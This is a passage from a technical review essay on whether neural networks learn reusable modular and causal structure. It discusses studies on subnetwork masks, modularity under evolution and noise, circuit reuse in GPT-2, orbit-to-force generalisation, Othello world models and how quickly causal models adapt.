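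Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle to reuse is routing. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and carry each answer to the right place. An ordinary network has to do this with the same weights that transform the data.

They also found signs of the problem in language. In the SCAN dataset, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a subset in which other verbs appeared in combinations but "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump", and in the LSTM the mask had removed nearly half of the output weights for the jump move. They inferred that the networks had special weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule. This inference is less secure than the one about addition,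 because the penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that fits the examples, and that may be a shortcut even in a network that also contains the general rule.

### More favourable results

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a similar mask on tasks that combine two rules. In one task, the network sees four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape lies inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the odd one out. It could learn separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or a single template for the combination.

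They trained a mask to isolate the weights for "inside", then ran the subnetwork on two sets of problems. In one set the odd image broke only the inside rule, and in the other only the touching rule. If the network has separate detectors, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" problems, and the rest of the network should do better on the "touching" ones. If the network instead uses a template for the combination, there would be no difference.

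ResNet50, an image network, often showed the pattern expected from separate detectors, as did BERT-Small, a small language model tested on similar problems about grammatical agreement. But in ResNet50 models trained on rules about both number and contact, contact had its own small subnetwork while number was spread more widely.

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so a mask might create a detector that the full network never used. Lepori and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure on networks with random weights. Three sets of results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of the random networks, but all the others did. They also found that language models first trained on general text formed separate subnetworks more consistently, but earlier training made no such difference for image models.

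These results fit the arithmetic experiments better than their different conclusions suggest. Lepori and colleagues looked for separation between different operations, which Csordás and colleagues had also found to some degree. They did not test whether two tasks that both need an "inside" detector would share one. They fairly criticise the SCAN experiment because nobody searched those networks for a general operation such as "repeat". Their own method is limited in a related way, because the experimenter must name the operations beforehand.

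### Pressures that produce modules

One response is to build modules into the network and let training decide how to use them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tried this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), using artificial data generated by known rules. Modular networks did best when the experimenters specified which module should handle each example. Networks that had to learn this assignment did worse. Some of their modules went nearly unused, a failure called collapse, and others handled a mixture of rules. Training can therefore fail to use modules well even when good ones are available.

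Another response is to change what training rewards. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks for 25,000 generations on a task with a tiny artificial retina, where the right answer depended on whether target patterns appeared on both the left and the right. Selection favoured accuracy alone in some populations, and accuracy together with few connections in others. The networks also selected for few connections ended with a clearly higher modularity score (Q) and solved the task at least as well. Earlier experiments had produced modules by alternating the goal during evolution, but here the goal never changed. Keeping left and right apart until the final step takes fewer connections, so selecting for few connections favours the modular solution without anyone specifying it.

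Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) used noise to produce modular networks in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output was a different function of its own input, but the wiring allowed signals from different inputs to mix. Ordinary training found a solution that mixed the signals and separated them again in later layers. Many more solutions do this than keep the signals separate throughout.

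They then added noise to each unit's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|<sup>α</sup>. With α = 0, the variance is the same at every level of activity. With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, which is roughly how some real neurons behave. With α = 2, the standard deviation grows in proportion to activity. No modules formed with α = 0, but four formed with both α = 1 and α = 2.

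The reason lies in how much error the noise adds to the output. For a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra error is

σ<sup>2</sup> ∑<sub>j</sub> |h<sub>j</sub>|<sup>α</sup> ∑<sub>k</sub> W<sub>kj</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where σ is the strength of the noise, h<sub>j</sub> is the activity of hidden unit j, and W<sub>kj</sub> is the weight from that unit to output k. The formula can be applied to the earlier example of two units that carry quantities a and b, either separately or as the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. In multiples of σ<sup>2</sup>, the extra error is:

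| Noise | a = 1, b = 0: separate | a = 1, b = 0: mixed | a = b = 1: separate | a = b = 1: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Constant noise favours neither arrangement. It has the same effect as weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and weight decay did not produce modules either. With α = 1, the mixed arrangement is penalised more than the modular one when only one quantity is active at a time, but less when both are equally active. Consistent with this, networks without an activation function formed modules under α = 1 noise in a further experiment when only one input at a time was non-zero.

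With α = 2 the two arrangements tie again, and networks without an activation function stayed mixed. The main networks, whose activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a tenth of their size, did form modules. An exact calculation is infeasible for such networks, so the evidence that the activation function breaks the tie comes from simulations and an approximate argument.

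Qian and colleagues turned the formula into a regulariser, a penalty added to the training error, and obtained the same modules without any noise. The effect was weaker with the tanh activation function, which levels off at high activity. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that single units in tanh networks do not specialise by task.

They measure modularity by comparing which inputs the neurons in a layer draw on, rather than by Q. From these similarities they compute a matrix that has one eigenvalue near zero for each separate cluster, so four clean modules give four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump to the fifth. As they increased the noise, this jump grew, but so did the error on new examples, even with the noise turned off for the test. They settled on a moderate noise level. Given enough training data, networks trained with the penalty also performed better than networks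 with weight decay when noise was added at test time, which is the benefit the penalty was derived to give.

The data requirement is a bigger difficulty for the causal argument. To discover that an output ignores an input, a network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as D × m<sup>D</sup>, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed to learn a function of one input. If m is 10, four inputs need about 40,000 examples and eight need about 800 million. A learner given the division into separate functions from the start could learn from about 10, since each example carries information about every function. Modules may reduce the data needed for later tasks, but finding them may take far more examples than they save on any one of those tasks.

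### The same output from different insides

The mask studies infer a network's organisation from its errors. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network draws a single image by taking each point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the colour at that point. Plotting one neuron's activity at every point gives a picture of what that neuron contributes.

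The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly selected images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues took a network that drew a skull, converted it to a standard layered form, and replaced its weights with random ones. They then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train it to reproduce the skull. The retrained network drew an almost identical skull.

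The two networks looked very different inside. The original had left-right symmetry from its early layers onward and contained only 24 distinct patterns. The copy had an irregular patchwork of patterns and no symmetry until its output layer. Changing a single weight in the original could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the copy it distorted the image in ways that had no evident meaning.

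Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because one regularity is split into redundant pieces instead of being reused, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. In these terms, the networks that learned addition twice were fractured but barely entangled. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, including in large models.

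The copy still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues measured the directions along which activity varies most, instead of single neurons. They also moved the weights in random directions, and the original still changed in meaningful ways while the copy did not. The weight changes are the better evidence that the disorder doesn't come from measuring single neurons, because they do not depend on a choice of axes for the activity. Neither test involved a search for the most favourable linear map, which Saha and colleagues needed to reveal the modules in the tanh networks they studied.

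The skulls are a weak guide to large models for other reasons. The copy was trained on one picture, so it met symmetry only once and could succeed by memorising both halves. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would unify the two halves, but leave that experiment to others. The original also had an advantage, because visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing images whose variations they liked. This favours networks that vary in ways people find meaningful, which is close to what the weight test measures. The comparison establishes that networks organised very differently can produce identical outputs, but not how common the bad kind of organisation is.

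Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate procedures for the same operation. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that it may have unified its arithmetic or just covered more cases with separate procedures. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and only inspecting the network could decide.

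### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder image network and retrained most of its weights by gradient descent. The result was partly organised, with many symmetrical patterns. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns, but only at certain network depths. The disorder therefore depends on wiring and depth as well as gradient descent.

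Their numerical score is harder to interpret. It is the share of non-zero weights that can be changed slightly with an image-reading model still recognising the object. Other pruning methods scored zero on all three test images, and theirs did not. But a weight with hardly any effect on the picture would also count, so the score measures robustness at least as much as meaningful organisation.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats Picbreeder with vision-language models (which process images and text) in place of the human visitors. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the gradient-trained copy, but it had no neat controls for features such as the mouth or eyes. Open-ended selection therefore seems to reduce fracture, though the finer organisation may have depended on human taste.

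Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get gradient descent itself to produce better-organised networks. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activity, and rewarded the main network both for correct outputs and for activity that the second network could reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly were visibly more regular internally.

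They also tested the method on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12, using a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. With weight decay alone, a typical run fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the examples it had not seen, a delay known as grokking. The fastest version of the new method needed about a twelfth as many steps in the median of eight runs. This is the strongest sign so far that the organisation of a network affects how soon it generalises. However, the method rewards compressibility, and Kumar and colleagues had warned that the most compressed skull network might still lack separate controls for its features, so the speed-up may come from regularity without any division into modules.

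Two members of this team, Lehman and Stanley, helped propose the original hypothesis. In a separate paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they report that well-organised image networks forget less during further training. Independent tests on networks that do tasks other than drawing pictures would be stronger evidence.

One study of that kind suggests the opposite. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Five hidden processes generated the data, but each combination of their outputs appeared as a single number from 0 to 431, which did not reveal that there were five processes.

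To predict well, a model has to keep track of what the sequence so far implies about each process. Two quantities are enough for one process, so tracking the five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions of activity, while tracking every joint combination takes 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activity fell to about 10. A joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. Results were similar in larger models, which had ample room for the joint representation. When Shai and colleagues altered the data so that separate tracking lost some accuracy, the models still learned the separate representation first and added dimensions later.

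Conventional training can therefore find the hidden parts of a problem, at least when there is plenty of data and the parts are as independent as these. The evidence concerns where the model holds its information, and no ablation confirms how the model uses that information. Three of the five processes were of the same type, and a model could reuse one set of weights to update its estimates of all three or learn the same update three times. The number of dimensions would be 10 in either case, so it doesn't show whether the model reuses weights.

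## Whether the learned structure persists across related tasks

Step 4 of the argument is that the structure a model has learned should carry over to a related task. This could happen in three ways. Reuse, in the sense of the adder experiments, means that one model relies on the same part for two tasks. Retention means that a part remains while further training changes the rest of the model. Convergence means that separately trained models learn the same part.

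The argument depends on reuse and retention. Convergence matters for a different reason. If several models independently learn the same part, that part probably reflects the problem rather than an accident of one training run. None of the three guarantees the others. The networks that learned addition twice showed no reuse, but training them further on one sum might well have left the weights for the other intact. The two skull networks drew the same picture without converging on the same parts.

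### Evolution under alternating goals

Simulated evolution is convenient for studying retention, because an experimenter can keep changing the goal and watch which parts of a network survive. A program scores a population of small networks, copies the better ones with random alterations, and repeats. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) periodically switched the goal between problems built from the same subproblems.

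One of their experiments used the eight-pixel retina that later appeared in the work on selecting for few connections. Under one goal, the network again had to report whether there were targets on both the left and the right. Under the other, it had to report whether there was a target on at least one side. Both goals require the same two detectors and differ only in how the last step combines the detectors' outputs.

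Networks evolved under a fixed goal had no clear division into modules, but those evolved under an alternating goal developed one group of units for each side and a small final part that combined the two signals. Only the final part had to change at each switch, and the networks adapted rapidly to each goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later studied a model simple enough to solve exactly in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Their model suggests a mechanism for the large speed-up that simulations had found when goals alternated in this way.

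The networks that evolved under a fixed goal could also have divided the work by side, but they did not. Selection for accuracy on a single goal does not favour that division. If a population evolved modules under alternating goals and the alternation then stopped, there would therefore be little selection pressure to keep them.

A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, tried to repeat the retina experiment and mostly failed. *Introduction - what is modularity, and why should we care?* reports that the networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. The team did not try Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, on logic circuits, and their replication was inexact because they used a simpler rule for choosing parents. They argue, reasonably, that an effect meant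 to explain modularity throughout biology should survive small changes like this.

Their proposed explanation exposes a gap in the reasoning, which compares a modular network only with a typical non-modular one. When the same two goals keep returning, selection can find an unusual non-modular network that happens to switch between them quickly. A modular network should adapt faster than a typical non-modular one because it has fewer dimensions to search after a switch, only a tenth as many if the final part holds a tenth of the network's parameters.

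A network for the retina task might never represent left and right separately, and compute only the number of targets present, which is 0, 1 or 2. It would switch goals by moving a single threshold, answering yes at 2 under the first goal and at 1 or more under the second. This network would adapt almost instantly, but the count would not be enough for a third goal such as "left but not right", which a network with separate detectors could reach by changing its final part. The Safety Camp team proposed testing this by drawing goals at random from a large set with shared subproblems and never repeating one. They also acknowledged that their search may have been unable to find the modular solutions.

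A single switch between goals avoids the problem, because the networks can't already have been selected for adapting to it. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports such a switch, from "and" to "or". Networks that had become modular under a penalty on connections adapted faster than networks that had evolved for accuracy alone. This is better evidence for step 4 than the results with alternating goals, although the goals again differed only in the final combination, where a modular network has the greatest advantage.

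Other simulations suggest that alternating goals do not reliably produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes model gene networks whose target alternated. Their modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the alternation. An earlier model by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner had produced modules with two partly overlapping targets, but it presented them simultaneously and represented gene activity differently. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that the form of the mutations also matters. Mutations that add a random number to a connection, a common choice in simulations, lead to modularity only in special situations. A shared set of subproblems makes modules useful, but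 whether a population acquires and keeps them depends on how the evolutionary search works.

### One position code in many arenas

Reuse can be tested in neural networks trained on several tasks at once. Saha and colleagues found separable subspaces in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, but tested only for parts that two tasks do not share. A study of simulated foraging comes closer to testing a shared part.

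Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents to survive on a grid of 96 by 96 squares (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*). An agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Every episode has a new layout, so an agent can't memorise where the food is. A recurrent network of 512 units gives the agent a memory.

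After exploring a new arena, successful agents returned to food patches by direct routes. To test whether the agents tracked their position, Simmons-Edler and colleagues froze each agent's weights, ran it in arenas it had not seen in training, and recorded the activity of its 512 recurrent units. They then fitted a linear decoder to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point from a weighted sum of these activities.

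A single decoder for each agent worked across many arenas, predicting the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than chance. The agents' representation of position therefore stayed usable across arenas and did not depend on the layout of a particular one. In causal terms, the layout changes between tasks while the rule that links movement to position stays the same.

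This is an easy case, however. The size and orientation of the grid never changed, so the same coordinates were valid everywhere. The decoder was fitted on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested on the last quarter, so it was tested only on later moments in the same arenas. The agents also needed more than reward to learn the code. Simmons-Edler and colleagues added a second training objective that required the network to output its position, and without it the decoder did no better than chance.

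Agents trained without the extra objective also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. This suggests that the position code helped on long journeys, but the comparison is between agents that were trained differently. Deleting the code from a trained agent would test more directly whether the agent relied on it. The experiment does not test retention, because the weights were frozen and the agents could not lose any part of what they had learned.

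### Circuits shared between language tasks

Researchers look for reuse in language models by comparing circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular computation. In transformers, these components are often attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a small language model from 2019.

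One task is to complete a sentence in which Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives a ring to someone. The model should answer "Matthew", the name that appears only once. In the other task, the model reads a description of three objects of different colours and has to name the colour of one of them. The wording of the two tasks has little in common, but both require the model to find a repeated word and use it to select another word to copy.

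To find the circuits, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a different input, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer. After finding the heads that affected the answer directly, they worked backwards, looking for the heads that affected those.

In the task with names, some heads detect that "Robert" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and mover heads then copy the name that remains. In the task with colours, detection heads detect that the question repeats an object's name. "Content gatherer" heads use this to direct the mover heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the level of random choice among the three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads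 had no such effect.

Merullo and colleagues report that the two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads found in either one, or 78 per cent. Of the other seven, four are only in the circuit for names and three are only in the circuit for colours. Measured as a share of the colour circuit's 28 heads, the overlap is 89 per cent. A different cut-off for importance would also change these figures, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

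The overlap is still far too large to be a coincidence, because random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about two. Not all circuits overlap this much. In the smaller GPT2-Small, other researchers found a circuit for comparing numbers that shared essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

But a shared head does not have to do the same job in both tasks. The inhibition heads were also active in the task with colours, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. An analysis that counted active heads would have counted these as reused, even though replacing their output slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer.

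Merullo and colleagues have stronger evidence than the overlap. During the task with colours, they adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the task with names. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the later heads responded as their role in the first task predicted. So the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads does the same thing in both tasks when it receives a suitable signal. This supports reuse of a computation, but it also shows that reuse may achieve little by itself, since the model already had a part that could almost have solved the task and still got about half the answers wrong without the intervention.

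Two tasks can also appear to share more structure than they do because their outputs have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects heads on problems written in symbols and measures their effect on problems in ordinary language, compared with an equal number of heads selected on the language problems themselves. The heads from the symbolic problems had positive effects, which is evidence of partial reuse. But both versions end in a yes or a no, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or only process the answer. The same doubt applies to the mover heads in GPT2-Medium, because both of its tasks end by copying a word. It applies less to the heads that detect repetition, which act earlier in the computation.

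Small changes to the wording can alter a circuit too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports that Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit for names on variants of the prompt and found that the model reused it but with additional input connections. De Varda and colleagues (2026) come closer to step 4 by asking whether the overlap between circuits predicts how accurately a model does arithmetic when the numbers appear as words instead of numerals.

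The circuit for names also provides some evidence of convergence. Other researchers had discovered it in GPT2-Small, and Merullo and colleagues found all its components in the separately trained GPT2-Medium. One component behaved differently. In GPT2-Small, the heads that lower a name's probability act on all the names, whereas the corresponding head in GPT2-Medium acts only on the repeated one. Because the two models belong to the same family, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

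### From orbits to forces

The most demanding test of step 4 starts with a model that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly and asks whether it can use what it has learned to predict forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, borrowed the idea from the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the same paths by a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems:

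F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>,

where F is the force between two bodies, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If a model had learned Newton's mechanism from orbits, a few examples of forces should be enough for it to predict the rest.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for unseen solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming each planet stayed where it was.

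They then trained the model further on the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In a larger version of the test, they trained it on the size of the force in 9,000 systems and on two observations from each of 1,000 test systems. Of the other points in the test systems, they kept the 5,000 most similar to the training examples, which should have made the task easier.

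To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)), and three of the five left out distance. For comparison, they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the force at a new point from the two most similar points with known forces, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The examples and the search method were therefore adequate for a learner that had the right variables.

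Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model applies a different law to each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the model missed Newton's law, because all five samples came from the predictions of one adapted model. If those predictions followed no simple formula, the search could easily find different bad formulas for different samples, even if the model computed a single complicated function throughout.

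The comparison also favours the simple predictor in one respect. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's orbit when its star is far heavier, so the positions alone do not reveal it. The two known observations from each test system were meant to help with this, since the masses stay constant within a system and only the distance varies. Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does carry information about both masses, but the resulting formula, m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>, was still wrong. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and it can't explain a failure to use distance.

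A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise the problem as well as solve it. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the result is not evidence about current models.

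### What survived in the board game

The same study also tested networks on the board game Othello, with results more favourable to step 4 than the orbit results. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves. The lists didn't show the board, but the networks' top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. To find out whether the networks relied on the board position, the researchers gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 examples. A network that had learned the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

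On the first score, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer with earlier training scored 0.70, the same as one that started the labelling task with random weights. A second score measured whether the network gave different labels to different boards. Earlier training made this worse, lowering the transformer's score from 0.84 to 0.62.

Networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same next moves were legal on both. Networks trained to draw the board often drew the wrong one, but with the right set of legal moves. Training to predict the next move had taught the networks enough about the board for that task, and they carried this coarser structure into the new one.

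It was still worth having. Three further tasks asked for simple facts about the board, and the transformer did better on all of them if it had first learned to predict moves:

| New task | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after learning to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black tiles or white ones? | 75% | 96% |
| Does black have more tiles in the top half or the bottom half? | 86% | 97% |
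| Does black have more tiles along the edge? | 97% | 99.6% |

So the model kept something useful even though it was far from having fully learned the board. The scores for the random labels compare a model against perfect knowledge of the game's state, and a model can fall short of that standard and still benefit greatly on particular tasks. Across the five kinds of network, those with better scores also tended to gain more on the new tasks, but five is a small number to infer a relationship from.

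The networks' design also mattered. In a simpler problem, a walker moved left and right along a line of five positions, and the networks saw only the moves. An LSTM scored 0.78 for treating equivalent sequences alike, while the transformer scored 0.48. Vafa and colleagues found the transformer consistently weaker than the other networks on this problem, although all of them made legal predictions every time. Success at the original task therefore didn't show which network had learned a structure it could use on other tasks.

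### Whether there was anything to persist

A defender of the causal argument can reply that the orbit model never learned Newton's mechanism. If so, the experiment shows a failure at step 3, that a model can come to mirror the mechanisms, and does not test whether a mechanism would persist once learned. Ellipses and gravitation fit the same orbits equally well, much as several causal graphs can fit the same data. The simulator itself computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. A model that stored the ellipses had captured a real regularity and did not need to compute forces until the task changed.

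Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence for this reply. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training it had no information that neighbouring bins were close together. In the trained model, the best linear readout of position from these symbols accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points, from which it would be difficult to calculate distances, let alone an inverse-square force.

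They therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up as the model fed its predictions back to itself, and could send the planet into the sun. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the model to correct such errors. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear readout of the ellipse's dimensions accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation, and a readout of force accounted for about 90 per cent. With only two positions, the force readout was the more accurate of the two, at 99.9 per cent.

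A standard approximation of Newton's equations explains why two positions might have this effect. If r<sub>t</sub> is the planet's position at step t and Δt is the time between steps, then

r<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sub>t</sub>(Δt)<sup>2</sup>,

where a<sub>t</sub> is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A model with only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to work out the acceleration. A model with a hundred can do either, and the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. The models with longer memories did in fact predict orbits more accurately, which means that training for accuracy alone would favour the version without the mechanism.

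The fix may be less general than it looks. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same gravitational pull, whereas the original study varied the star's mass tenfold. If the mass is unknown, the model would need at least three positions to estimate the pull and predict the next position, because a heavier star would bend the same path more sharply. Choosing a memory of exactly two steps also requires knowing beforehand what kind of law governs the data.

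More importantly for step 4, Liu and colleagues looked for forces with linear readouts, which can't show that a model uses the information, and did not train the model further to predict forces from a few examples. It is still unknown whether the model with two positions would pass the test that the original model failed. They expect a model with the true mechanism to generalise to unfamiliar situations, but offer this as speculation.

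Experiments with Rubik's Cubes give some indication that clearly learning the state of a problem helps a model when its task later changes. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained some transformers explicitly to predict the state of the cube as well as to choose moves. Linear readouts recovered the state more accurately from these transformers, and interventions on their internal activity steered them more reliably. These models also improved more during later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. When the amount of task-specific training was held fixed, readout accuracy strongly predicted how much a model improved.

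This is consistent with the defenders' claim that structure persists and helps once a model has it. But these models had it because the experimenters supplied the state as a training target, which is possible only when someone already knows what the state is. When the total number of examples is fixed, training on the state also leaves fewer examples for the task. Under that constraint, Gupta and Leslie found that accuracy was highest when only a small fraction of the examples went to learning the state and the rest to the task itself.

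## How fast a causal model adapts when one mechanism changes

Step 5 is the prediction that a model with the right structure needs less training after a change. The orbit models could not test it because they may never have had that structure. In a cleaner test, researchers build the correct causal graph into one model and a wrong graph into another. They then change one mechanism and measure how much further training each model needs to adapt to data from the changed source.

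### Counting the parameters that have to change

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues ran this test in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019). They used two variables, A and B, where A causes B and each takes N possible values. The causal model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the reversed model stores P(B) and P(A | B). As in the umbrella example, the two models predict equally well once they are well trained, until the distribution changes. Bengio and colleagues then changed P(A), kept P(B | A) the same, and let both models adapt by gradient descent.

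Gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount that depends on how steeply the error falls. This slope is the parameter's gradient. Their first proposition is that, averaged over the new data, the gradient is zero for every parameter of a mechanism that meets three conditions:

- the model learned the mechanism correctly before the change;
- the mechanism's inputs in the model are the variable's true causes;
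- the real mechanism did not change.

Such parameters already have the best values for the new data, so no small adjustment improves them. In the causal model, P(B | A) meets all three conditions. In the reversed model, neither P(B) nor P(A | B) does, because both depend on P(A).

The probabilities in a distribution over N values sum to one, so N − 1 numbers specify it, and the causal model has to relearn only those. The reversed model has to relearn N − 1 numbers for P(B) and another N − 1 for each of the N rows of P(A | B), which makes N<sup>2</sup> − 1. With N = 10, that is 9 numbers against 99. In many models, sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given error, grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Bengio and colleagues infer that the number of examples needed may be proportional to N for the causal model and to N<sup>2</sup> for the reversed model.

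The experiment used N = 10, with 100 starting distributions and 100 changes to each, for a total of 10,000 runs. The models took one training step for each new example. The causal model adapted faster, and most of its advantage came in the first 10 to 20 examples. The reversed model eventually predicted equally well. The right graph therefore helps mainly when new data are scarce.

The proposition also applies to larger graphs, and a model can benefit without getting the whole graph right. For each mechanism whose causes it has identified correctly, the model has less to relearn when a change leaves that mechanism alone. But the experiment changed only the distribution of the cause. Bengio and colleagues mention that the advantage would have been smaller if P(B | A) had changed instead.

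### Why distance matters more than the count

*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) identifies a flaw in this reasoning. The standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model after each example or small batch, typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change.

Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the model's parameters before adaptation and θ* the nearest set of parameters that fits the new distribution exactly. The squared distance between them is

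δ = ‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ*‖<sup>2</sup>,

the sum of the squared changes in all the parameters. If the model takes T steps of size η/√T and then uses the average of its parameters along the way, its expected error is at most

(δ/η + ηG<sup>2</sup>) / (2√T),

where G is a limit on the length of the gradient. G is the same for both models, and so is the error at the start, because both begin with the same joint distribution. The guarantees therefore differ only through δ. With the best choice of η, the number of steps needed to guarantee an error of ε is G<sup>2</sup>δ/ε<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the squared distance doubles the number of examples.

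This is an upper limit on the error, and a model with a looser limit could still learn faster in practice. Le Priol and colleagues therefore checked the distance against simulations, in which models that started further from their targets tended to have larger errors after 100 steps.

For a change to the cause, they prove that

δ<sub>reversed</sub> ≥ N × δ<sub>causal</sub>.

In the proof, each model stores a score for every value of a variable and converts the scores into probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the score for A = a given B = b is the score for A = a plus a term that depends only on P(B | A). Changing P(A) does not change that term, so each of the N rows of P(A | B) moves exactly as far as P(A) does. Any movement in P(B) adds to the total distance. With N = 10, the reversed model's squared distance from its target is therefore at least ten times the causal model's, which is close to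 the ratio of eleven from the parameter count.

### When the wrong model is nearer

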